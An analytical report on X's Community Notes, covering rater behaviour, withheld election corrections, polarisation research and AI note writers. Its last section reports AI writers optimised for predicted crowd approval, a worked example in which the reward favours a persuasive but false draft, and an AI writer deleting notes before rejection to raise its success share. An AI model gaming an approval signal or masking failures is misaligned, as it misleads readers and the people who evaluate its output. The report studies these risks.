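The people who cast these votes differ from typical contributors. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of raters had cast about four-fifths of the ratings. They estimated each person's leaning from whether their ratings tended to defend or criticise posts by Democrats and Republicans, then divided raters into ten groups by activity. The most active tenth was the most sharply split, with an Ashman's D of 4.2 compared with 2.8 for the least active tenth. It also leaned Republican, whereas raters overall leaned slightly Democratic.

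Nudo and colleagues ran X's algorithm on the full data with the most active raters left out. When they removed ten people, 4,587 of 152,565 notes (3%) lost their Helpful status. When they removed 10,000 people, fewer than 1% of raters, only 69% of the notes that were Not Helpful either before or after the removal were Not Helpful both times.

Removing the busiest voters will change the results of any method that adds up votes, and these people had cast a great many. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the instability comes from who these people are rather than how many ratings they cast. Still, in practice only people who rate notes can block them. If the most active members of each camp are more partisan than the rest, a note may fail even though it would have satisfied most people on both sides.

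### Writers whose notes nobody sees

Most authors can expect a note to remain hidden from the public, which might discourage them from continuing. According to Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The share of notes reaching Helpful status has also been falling, broadly since May 2024.

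To test whether publication makes new authors more likely to write a second note, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared those whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold with those whose first note scored just below it. Luck largely determines which side of the line such notes fall on, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Publication seemed to raise the chance of a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from a base of about 69%. But the confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the study cannot establish that publication had any effect.

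In May 2025, X accidentally stopped displaying any notes for a short time, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Some may have stayed away because the notes had vanished, but others may not have noticed, and an outage could deter people for other reasons.

Repeated failure might discourage people more than one failure does, but the study looked only at first notes and combined all topics. If publication does matter to note writers, those who write about elections would have the most reason to give up, and fewer political notes would be submitted for rating. No one seems to have tested this yet.

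### The Los Angeles vote count

In June 2026, X withheld corrections to a claim that anyone could check against public records. Los Angeles held the first round of its mayoral election on 2 June, and posts soon claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to a delay in the Associated Press's automated results feed. The feed had added votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, 60 seconds before it added votes for Pratt's group. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates, which together gave Pratt 21,870 votes and Bass 12,850.

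The county's records contradicted the claim, and so did the US Attorney in Los Angeles, an official in the Trump administration's Justice Department. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, but X had shown none of the 60 by 10 June.

A tracking tool that separates notes with few ratings from notes on which raters disagree put nearly all of these notes in the second group, so a lack of attention does not explain why they were withheld. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact-check. That is the most plausible explanation, but DiResta worked from the notes and their statuses and did not break the ratings down by political camp. Some contributors might instead have rejected a note because they preferred another on the same post.

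X also withheld the nine notes that were wrong. Eight argued that the claim was true, one on the grounds that the odds of such a result were "1 in trillions". The ninth came from X's own AI drafting tool, which confirmed that the screenshot was real but missed the reason for it. A lower threshold would have let through more of the corrections, and perhaps some of these wrong notes too.

### When withholding a note is the right decision

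People who defend the bridging rule can point to Birdwatch's early vote count, which approved the note defending Tim Pool's false claim about the 2020 election. Under a vote count, an organised or merely larger camp could get its own notes approved whenever it liked. The notes that pass under the bridging rule today seem mostly accurate, at least on some subjects. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% accurate. In the simulations without polarised camps or dishonest raters, the notes the algorithm displayed were on average only about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection.

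The other argument is that withholding contested notes protects trust. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) suggest in *The trust-consensus paradox* that people across the political spectrum trust Community Notes partly because it stays out of the most divisive disputes. If X displayed more contested notes, it might lose the trust that makes any note worth displaying. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and trust may depend more on the notes' explanations and sources than on their rarity. They also found that this caution withholds good notes. They examined the 25 most-voted notes about the 2024 US election and considered 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two.

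How strong these arguments are depends on what the raters disagree about:

- **A minority view** is an opinion that few raters share, such as that a city should spend less on policing. It may be perfectly reasonable, but a note is a poor place to argue for it, and little is lost if X leaves it out.
- **A contested fact** is a factual question that the evidence has not yet settled, such as the number of deaths in the first hours of a disaster. Disagreement among raters is a useful warning here, and waiting is usually sensible.
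- **A false claim** is one that the available evidence contradicts, however many people believe it. If X withholds the correction, the people who reject the evidence have decided what everyone else sees.

All three can produce the same ratings, with 90% approval in one camp and 10% in the other. The algorithm then gives all three notes the same score, because its only input is who voted for what. We also can't tell which side has the facts right from the size of its camp. A correction that only the minority accepts may be right, and the majority's veto will still keep it hidden.

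The right level of caution also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that a wrong note does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. X should then display a note only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct, and few notes will meet that standard if the raters are split and nobody has any other information. In Los Angeles, however, the county had published the count, so the corrections were close to 100% likely to be right, whatever the raters thought.

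*Bridging Systems* (2023) describes the purpose of bridging as increasing understanding and trust across divides and making room for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". Showing no note under a disputed post avoids an unfair correction, but it doesn't tell readers that contributors disagree about the evidence. Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account when ranking, so that controversial subjects do not drop out. Community Notes could do this by comparing election notes with each other and showing the best of them, even if they fall short of the standard for notes about scams. Some of those notes would then appear despite one camp's objections, which X adopted the bridging rule to prevent.

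## What consensus ranking does to polarisation among readers

Most people who use X never rate a note. They see the few notes that pass the bridging rule and nothing of the dispute over the rest, so a system with deeply divided raters could still calm its readers, or annoy them. Polarisation among readers can mean three different things:

- **Opinion polarisation** is the distance between people's views on issues such as immigration.
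- **Affective polarisation** is hostility between groups. Surveys usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtract the score for the other party from the score for their own.
- **Partisan behaviour** is what people do along party lines, such as sharing only news that flatters their side.

Disagreement and dislike need not change together. Two people can disagree about taxes as much as ever and still come to dislike each other less. Research on displayed notes mostly covers behaviour, while experiments on whole feeds mostly cover hostility.

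### How notes affect the spread of posts

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which contributors had proposed notes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average matched the post's history up to the moment its note appeared, and treated any later gap as the effect of the note. After 48 hours, the average effects were:

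| | Change in growth after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The totals fell much less because most of the activity came before the note.

A larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), got a similar result with a different method. It paired posts that had displayed notes with similar posts that had not. Reposts fell by 61.2% relative to the matched posts in the 12 hours after display, but total reposts fell by only 14.9%. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, whereas posts had on average collected half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. The researchers estimate that showing every note two hours after the post would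 have cut total reposts by 52.3%.

Delay probably also explains why an earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), found no significant effect. However, the study compared posts from before and after the programme's expansion and did not follow each post before and after its own note.

Neither of the two positive studies measures polarisation. The closest evidence is a comparison of reposters, in which notes reduced reposts by 62.5% among left-leaning users and 62.6% among right-leaning users. At those rates, if 80 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning people were about to repost a false claim, a note would reduce those numbers to about 30 and 7.5. The claim would reach fewer people, but 80% of those reposting it would still be right-leaning. Notes reduced reposts less for political posts and among reposters who had previously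 interacted with the post's author.

### Trust, and whose posts get notes

Community notes might widen the political divide if only one party trusted them. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts to 1,810 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to see the misleading posts with either a simple warning flag or a note explaining what was wrong. People on both sides of politics trusted the notes more than the flags, and the notes also helped them identify misleading posts. The explanation seemed to matter more than the fact that ordinary users had written it. Higher trust on both sides does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between them, and the experiment did not test whether requiring consensus makes a note more trustworthy.

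Republicans' posts receive more Helpful notes than Democrats' posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed. Of the 19,569 notes that reached Helpful status, 69.8% were on posts by Republicans, or 2.3 for every one on a post by a Democrat.

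That ratio is the product of two roughly equal factors. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to pass (10.4% against 6.8%). Contributors' own politics could explain the extra proposals, but the higher pass rate is harder to explain that way, because people who flag the other side too eagerly should produce weaker notes, which fail more often. Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans received more notes because they posted more, but found that Democrats posted more.

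This is good evidence that the two sides differ in how often they post misleading claims. The exact ratio is less certain because the algorithm can tilt towards the larger camp, as in the example of camps of 70 and 30. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* also found that notes on left-leaning authors' posts were more likely to disappear after display, which adds to the imbalance readers see. By contrast, earlier work cited in that paper found that ordinary users who ask X for a note disproportionately ask about Democrats' posts.

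The imbalance could affect polarisation, but it is not a measure of it. A Republican who keeps seeing fellow Republicans corrected might become more careful about what to believe, or might decide that the system is hostile. Renault and colleagues did not survey readers, and Drolsbach and colleagues' participants judged a fixed set of posts, which differs from seeing months of corrections aimed mostly at one's own side.

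### Do corrected authors retreat to their own side?

The closest evidence on echo chambers concerns the people whose posts get corrected. *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter replies linking to the fact-checking site PolitiFact with displayed Community Notes. The study followed 7,733 corrected users through 712,948 tweets that cited news sources.

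The share of tweets citing a source from the opposing side fell by 1.0 percentage point immediately after a PolitiFact reply and rose by 0.3 points after a Community Note (confidence interval −0.8 to 1.4). The estimate for notes is imprecise, but the difference between the two kinds of correction was statistically significant. Authors who received a note also temporarily wrote about slightly more varied topics.

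This comparison of notes and replies measures partisan behaviour, and it suggests that notes avoid a harm that personal corrections cause. It is only weak evidence for the consensus rule itself, because notes and replies also differed in tone, readability and speed, and a politely worded reply might have worked just as well.

### Reranking the whole feed

A note changes what people see about one post, whereas a ranking algorithm affects everything in their feed. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta ran several large experiments in which they gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation or political attitudes.

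Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, had more success by targeting hostile posts directly. They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and altered their feeds through a browser extension. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it showed other participants extra hostile posts.

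*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the effects in degrees on the feeling thermometer. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Participants also felt less angry and sad while scrolling if they saw fewer hostile posts, and more so if they saw more, but these differences did not appear in the survey taken the day after the experiment ended. Because the survey was taken so soon, it could not measure how long the changes in warmth lasted.

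Piccardi and colleagues ranked posts by hostility towards opponents rather than by agreement. Someone could argue fiercely for a tax cut and keep their place in the feed if they did not treat opponents as enemies. The experiment therefore tests the effect of hiding hostility, not disagreement.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to consensus ranking, and for much longer. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to keep their normal feeds or get one of five alternatives. The effects below are in standard deviations of an index that combines the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people are having friends from each party.

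| Algorithm | What it did | Change in affective polarisation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties were predicted to value | −0.011 | 0.018 |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | 0.019 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 | 0.017 |
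| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | 0.019 |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044 | 0.017 |
| All five together | | −0.027 | 0.012 |

Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. This change is not significant at the 5% level on its own, but the fall in the combined index is. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree narrowing with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, although that figure covers only feelings towards the other party. In the longer experiment, about half of the change came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Empathy and support for political violence did not change significantly, but general trust in other people rose slightly.

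Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to Community Notes, and it had no detectable effect on polarisation. A language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging it would be to an average Republican and an average Democrat. Posts needed at least 3 on both scores, and those whose lower score was highest were the most likely to appear.

This is weak evidence against consensus ranking. The standard error implies a confidence interval from about −0.046 to 0.024, so the true effect could be zero or as large as that of the most successful algorithms. The team did not systematically check whether real Republicans and Democrats agreed with the model's scores. The experiment also did not cover phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey.

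### If writers adapt to the ranking

Advocates of bridging expect it to have a larger effect by changing what people write than by changing what they read. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn argue in *Bridging Systems* that ranking by engagement rewards people for being divisive, and that rewarding approval across groups would change what they publish. Thorburn also helped to build Diverse Approval. The feed experiments could not test whether writers would respond this way, since they had no way of knowing that a few thousand people's feeds had changed.

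Suppose a writer has two drafts on the same subject, and an audience that is 80% allies and 20% opponents.

| | Allies who like it | Opponents who like it | Whole audience | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combative draft | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| Measured draft | 65% | 55% | 63% | 55% |

A platform that ranks posts by approval from whichever group likes them less rewards measured posts over the combative ones that would do better on a platform that counts likes. If many writers switched to a measured style, even readers who never noticed the ranking would see less hostility in the posts they read.

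The result depends on writers wanting reach from the algorithm more than approval from their followers, and being able to guess what opponents will like. It also requires that they can write something measured on the issue. If nothing they honestly believe would win over opponents, the same reward encourages them to change the subject or post on another platform.

The available evidence on authors is discouraging, but it concerns a penalty for bad posts rather than the reward for good ones that the theory describes. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note was displayed, or around an equivalent date for similar posts whose notes never appeared. After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% relative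 to the comparison group (confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%), and the number of misleading, highly toxic or political posts did not change significantly.

The quarter of accounts that had been the most misleading posted 10.2% more after a correction. They may also have published about 8% more misleading posts, but this estimate is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The clearest increase, 11.9%, was in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic. The researchers could not tell whether these accounts had moved to subjects that attract less scrutiny or whether they mostly write such posts anyway.

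Note writers face the reward that Ovadya and Thorburn describe, but Bertani and colleagues' comparison of notes from before and after the switch to the bridging rule was too small to show whether the notes improved.

### How readers change their minds

Even if a feed fills up with posts that both sides like, its effect on opinions depends on how people respond to views unlike their own. In the simplest models of opinion dynamics, everyone repeatedly moves part of the way towards what they see. Suppose two camps sit at −1 and +1, and every post they see is at 0. If people move a tenth of the way each week, the gap between the camps shrinks from 2 to 1.8 after one week and to 0.7 after ten.

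Other models assume that people ignore views too far from their own. If the limit is 0.8, the camps at −1 and +1 never move. Moderates at −0.5 and +0.5 still drift together, which leaves a tighter centre and two camps as far apart as before. A third kind of model assumes that people read mixed evidence as support for what they already think. Pranav Dandekar, Ashish Goel and David Lee showed in 2013 that opinions can then move apart even when everyone sees the same material.

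The feed experiments cannot settle which assumption is right, because their main outcomes were feelings towards the parties and not positions on issues.

### When a minority goes quiet

A different worry, drawn from models of silence, is that showing less disagreement could set off Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence. Suppose 60 people support a policy and always say so, while 40 oppose it. Ten of the opponents always speak. Another ten speak only if opponents seem to make up at least 20% of the conversation, and the remaining twenty only if that share seems to be at least 25%. The platform then starts hiding two-thirds of the opponents' posts.

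| Stage | Opponents speaking | Apparent opposition |
|---|---|---|
| All posts are visible | 40 | 40% |
| The platform hides two-thirds of opponents' posts | 40 | 18% |
| Opponents who feel outnumbered stop | 10 | 5% |
| The platform shows everything again | 10 | 14% |
| Five silent opponents decide to speak | 15 | 20% |
| Five more follow | 20 | 25% |
| The other twenty follow | 40 | 40% |

Nobody changes their mind at any stage. Opposition looks negligible in the middle of the table and remains low after the platform stops hiding posts. Then five people speak up and the apparent consensus collapses. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of tipping in 1978, using the example of a crowd in which each person joins a riot once enough others have. Kuran's account of Eastern Europe in 1989 has the same structure.

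The false consensus in this example depends on the platform hiding only one side's posts. If it hid two-thirds of everyone's posts, opponents would still make up 40% of what people saw and none of them would fall silent. A bridging rule withholds one-sided material from both camps, so it should not start a spiral by itself. It could if it favoured the larger camp, or if minority-aligned raters conformed and let more of the majority's notes through. The example also assumes that people judge the climate of opinion from a single platform and have nowhere else to speak.

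Consensus ranking could also give readers a more accurate impression of one another. On an ordinary feed, moderates may be the quiet group, because the most partisan users post the most and the algorithm spreads their posts widely. Readers then overestimate how hostile everyone is. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* tested this in a field experiment on a live platform, using an algorithm that gave less weight to politically extreme users. Participants saw less hostile, moralised content, judged more accurately what others considered normal in political discussion, and enjoyed the platform no less.

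The Challenging Stereotypes algorithm had a similar aim but did not work as well. Its designers hoped to correct exaggerated beliefs about opponents. Participants' estimates of the other party's support for political violence did not improve, and if anything got slightly worse (by 0.072 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.037).

### Does the hostility go somewhere else?

*Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2024) compared replies written before and after a note appeared, using 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts. After the note appeared, anger in the replies rose by 13.2%, and moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at perceived wrongdoing, rose by 16.0%. Both increases were larger on political posts.

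However, Slaughter and colleagues found that notes also reduce the number of later replies by 21.9%. If each reply is 13.2% angrier on average, total anger falls by roughly 12% (0.781 × 1.132 ≈ 0.88), and the same calculation for moral outrage gives a fall of about 9%. These figures are rough because the two studies cover different posts, and on political posts the total may not have fallen at all. The anger is also mostly about the post or its author, and some of it may be disapproval of a false claim rather than dislike of the other party.

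Whether hostility moves to other platforms is unknown. In the six-month experiment, people spent about 0.4 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.3 more on X. Stray and colleagues measured time use only on computers and for those three sites, so they could not have seen an argument move to a phone or a private chat group.

The evidence so far suggests that showing people less hostility makes them slightly less hostile. It does not establish that showing them less disagreement has the same effect, and the one algorithm that selected posts for predicted approval from both parties made no detectable difference. There appears to be no direct evidence for Community Notes, since nobody seems to have randomly varied whether people see notes and then asked how they feel about the other party. X could run such an experiment fairly easily. During the pilot, it compared users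 who saw notes with a control group and found that notes reduced likes and reposts of misleading posts by 25% to 34%. Repeating that test for a few months with a feeling thermometer at the end would measure the effect on readers' hostility, but not any change in what writers post.

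## AI note writers rewarded for the crowd's approval

Since September 2025, AI programs have written a growing share of Community Notes, and their operators can tune them to the bridging rule far more closely than a person could adapt to it. When X opened its AI Note Writer programme on 1 July 2025, it said that contributors' ratings could help developers build more accurate and less biased AI, and called this "a powerful feedback loop" (quoted in The Week, 2025). People still do all the rating. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator.

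### How AI programs earn the right to write

Human newcomers earn the right to write by agreeing with verdicts. AI programs earn it by submitting test notes, and Miller and colleagues describe three checks that X runs on the latest 50:

- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- An automatic classifier must find at least 98% of them free of harassment and abuse.
- Another classifier, ClaimOpinion, predicts from past ratings and verdicts whether people will find a note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the lowest fifth of notes that became Helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the lowest twentieth.

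Once X admits a program, the program's daily note limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its Helpful notes minus the number of its Not Helpful notes, divided by the total number of its recent notes. X usually excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings from this calculation.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
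| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 (the maximum) | 100 |

These limits reward caution. A note that splits raters and stays undecided counts against its AI writer once it has ten ratings, whereas human authors lose writing access only after Not Helpful verdicts. Suppose half of a program's notes are political and have a hit rate of 5%, while the other half have a hit rate of 25%. The overall hit rate is 15%, so the program may write 200 notes a day. If its operator stops it from writing political notes, the hit rate rises to 25% and the limit to 500, provided there are enough other posts to write about.

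### Writing for the predicted verdict

X's own team runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, which produced 52% of the notes that became Helpful in June 2026. It relies on predictions of the crowd's verdict at almost every step:

1. A model estimates which posts will end up with a Helpful note, and the program skips the least promising ones.
2. Two versions of Grok, X's language model, research the post and write up to three drafts each. X trained one of them on data about what people had previously found helpful.
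3. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to become Helpful.
4. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three. X supplies the ratings in three groups, according to the raters' position on the axis, so the program has data on which side objects.

The Community Writer forecasts the verdict on a note and is rewarded for matching it. This differs from strategic conformity by a rater, because the program has no private opinion of the note to suppress. It checks facts and does not write a note if a post seems accurate or good sources are missing. Predicted approval then largely determines which of the remaining drafts raters see. The program does not vote, so it adds no insincere votes to the data, but it influences which notes raters evaluate.

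In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) had proposed a more direct version of this training, called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their team included members of X's Community Notes staff. In their proposal, one model predicts how different kinds of raters would vote on a draft. The system converts these predicted votes into an expected note intercept and uses it as the reward for training the writer.

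Suppose a post says that murders in a city have doubled, when official figures show a rise of 4%. Under the assumptions of the earlier example with two camps, the note intercept is the average of the camps' approval rates minus 0.2. A program has three drafts:

| Draft | Predicted approval, left | Predicted approval, right | Predicted intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the figure and explains how the post's chart misleads | 90% | 40% | 0.45 |
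| Gives the figure only | 85% | 65% | 0.55 |
| Wrongly blames a recording error, with an impressive-looking source | 88% | 78% | 0.63 |

All three drafts would pass the 0.40 threshold, but the highest reward would go to the inaccurate one. If fact-checking removed that draft, the highest reward would go to whichever of the other two explains less.

Li and colleagues warned that an AI writer trained to maximise predicted helpfulness could become good at writing persuasive but false notes, or could settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They also warned that better models could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. They suggested rewarding new approaches as well as high scores, and giving raters AI tools that generate arguments for and against a note.

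An incorrect note can do harm even if it is never displayed. In autumn 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed an incorrect note about the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. Columbia Journalism Review reported that X never displayed the note, but screenshots of it spread.

### The first seven months

Purnell (2026) analysed public data from September 2025 to March 2026 in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. X had approved 27 AI accounts, and 24 of them wrote notes. They produced 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those that reached Helpful status. Their monthly output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February.

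| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Became Helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Became Not Helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Helpful share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Became Helpful: politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Became Helpful: war and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Became Helpful: celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Became Helpful: satire and jokes | 25.9% | 6.6% |
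| Ratings used per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |

Purnell prefers to measure quality by the share of verdicts that are Helpful, because this leaves out notes that too few people have rated. It also leaves out notes on which the two sides disagree, so it is a weak measure of how a writer performs on contested subjects. An AI writer can also raise the share by deleting notes before they are rejected, as the Community Writer did in June.

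Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. Raters gave this reason in half of their Not Helpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly said that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

R Street opposes European-style regulation of content moderation. It wants Congress to override state AI laws that would affect moderation and fact-checking, and to preserve Section 230, which shields American platforms from liability for users' posts. It also wants continued funding for federal statistics, which note writers often cite. The study is weak evidence for most of these positions, because it compares writers on one platform rather than legal systems. Purnell argues that state laws would burden the small operators behind the most productive AI writers,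 but also says the operators' identities are unknown. Miller and colleagues have since described X itself as the largest operator.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

AI writers may succeed more often partly because they choose easier posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided much of this problem by running their own AI writer and comparing its notes with human notes on the same posts. The AI writer produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026, and about half of those posts also had human notes. On these shared posts, 18.0% of the human notes became Helpful, about twice the rate for human notes in Purnell's data. The choice of posts could therefore explain much of the gap Purnell found, though Li and Bakker studied only one AI writer.

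Li and Bakker's own AI writer had a Helpful rate of 13.1%, lower than that of human writers. But X gives AI writers access to a post only after users have flagged it, so human notes often came first and collected more ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The average score was then 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. AI notes still scored slightly higher after adjusting for differences between posts, but the difference in Helpful rates was not statistically significant.

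They also modelled 108,169 individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to each rater's place on the axis. Their published coefficients imply the following differences, with negative positions on the left:

| Rater's position | AI notes' average rating minus human notes' |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | +0.05 |
| −0.5 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +0.10 |
| +0.5 | +0.01 |
| +0.8 | −0.09 |

AI notes therefore had a clear advantage among raters in the centre and on the left, almost none among typical right-leaning raters, and a disadvantage further right. The bridging rule aims for more even appeal than this. One possible reason for the unevenness is that the AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes several times as often as human authors did, while human authors more often cited posts on X.

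Raters ticked "incorrect" about equally often for AI and human notes, in 24.0% and 22.6% respectively of the ratings that could include a criticism. This is mildly reassuring about accuracy, but raters misled by a note would not tick "incorrect". Testing for persuasive falsehoods would require experts to check AI notes that reached Helpful status.

### Do AI writers avoid contested posts?

The AI programme could draw more attention to political posts, because X chooses the posts it offers to AI writers largely from users' requests for notes. *Request a Note* examined 98,685 requested posts and found that human contributors neglected the political content that requesters emphasised. An AI writer that followed the requests would partly offset this neglect.

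AI writers follow requests selectively. The largest feed that X offers them contains about 24,000 posts a day, and the Community Writer's first model lets through only 17% of them. The feed covers 73.4% of the posts on which a human note became Helpful before this filtering, and 55.8% afterwards. The filter therefore discards about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which people reached agreement.

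AI writers still write about politics, and in Purnell's data their political notes became Helpful nearly three times as often as human ones. But they may have picked less contentious political posts. AI writers labelled 39.4% of the posts they wrote about as manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for human writers, and a fake photograph of a politician is probably easier to agree on than a claim about immigration. Comparing the requested posts that AI and human writers skip within the same political topics would show whether AI writers avoid the most divisive ones.

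AI writers do reach posts that human writers miss. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had no human proposal, while 30% had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but human writers may not have noticed the post. The figures fit the opinion of the 29 fact-checkers interviewed in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), who thought that AI writers could support human fact-checking but not replace it.

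### Which viewpoints reach the raters

In Purnell's data, every AI note called the post misleading, while 17.6% of human notes said it was not. Purnell believed X's software gave AI writers no other choice, but X's developer guide lists a "not misleading" label. As AI writers' share of notes grows, raters may see fewer arguments in a post's defence unless human contributors supply them.

The evidence on sources is less worrying. In Li and Bakker's comparison, the ten most common sources had a combined share of roughly 45% for AI notes and 41% for human ones. Li and Bakker had asked their program to look for sources across the political spectrum, which other operators may not do. Purnell's figures suggest that AI writers draw on a much narrower range of sources than human writers do. Ten websites account for about 30% of AI writers' citations but only 4% of human writers', although the two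 groups wrote about different posts.

The number of human notes could matter more than the style of AI notes. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more new Helpful notes per day in September 2026 than a year earlier. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of them, as in June, human authors wrote at most 48% of 1.86 times the old total, or about 11% fewer Helpful notes than before. That would not prove that AI drove people away, because the share of notes becoming Helpful had been falling since 2024, and in Purnell's data the number of notes that people proposed stayed fairly stable.

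X has also tried to combine AI drafting with human opinions. On 5 February 2026, it launched collaborative notes, as Engadget reported in *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. When a contributor with a Writing Impact of at least ten requests a note, Grok drafts one. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system decides whether to rewrite it.

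*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The system adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. This is reasonable for a fact-check, but it means contributors who object to a note's values have little influence on its text. Final versions scored higher on average than first drafts. Improvements tended to be smaller after suggestions from contributors far from the centre of the axis.

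Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. If the 1.8% counts each version of a note separately, at most about 3.3% of the posts received a Helpful collaborative note. One likely reason for the low rate is a shortage of raters, since the median collaborative note had five raters and the median human note had 23. But 76.5% of the posts had no other note, so without the feature raters would have had no proposed note to consider for those posts.

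### A verdict that is easier to guess

AI writers could also encourage strategic conformity among the people who rate their notes. X labels AI-written notes on the rating screen, and in Purnell's data 88.8% of the verdicts on these notes were Helpful. A contributor who voted Helpful on every AI note without reading it would therefore have matched the verdict about 89% of the time, well above the 66% that X's filter requires. The same habit would have matched about 69% of the verdicts on human notes. These insincere votes would then become training data, and AI writers would learn to produce more of the notes that raters expect to pass.

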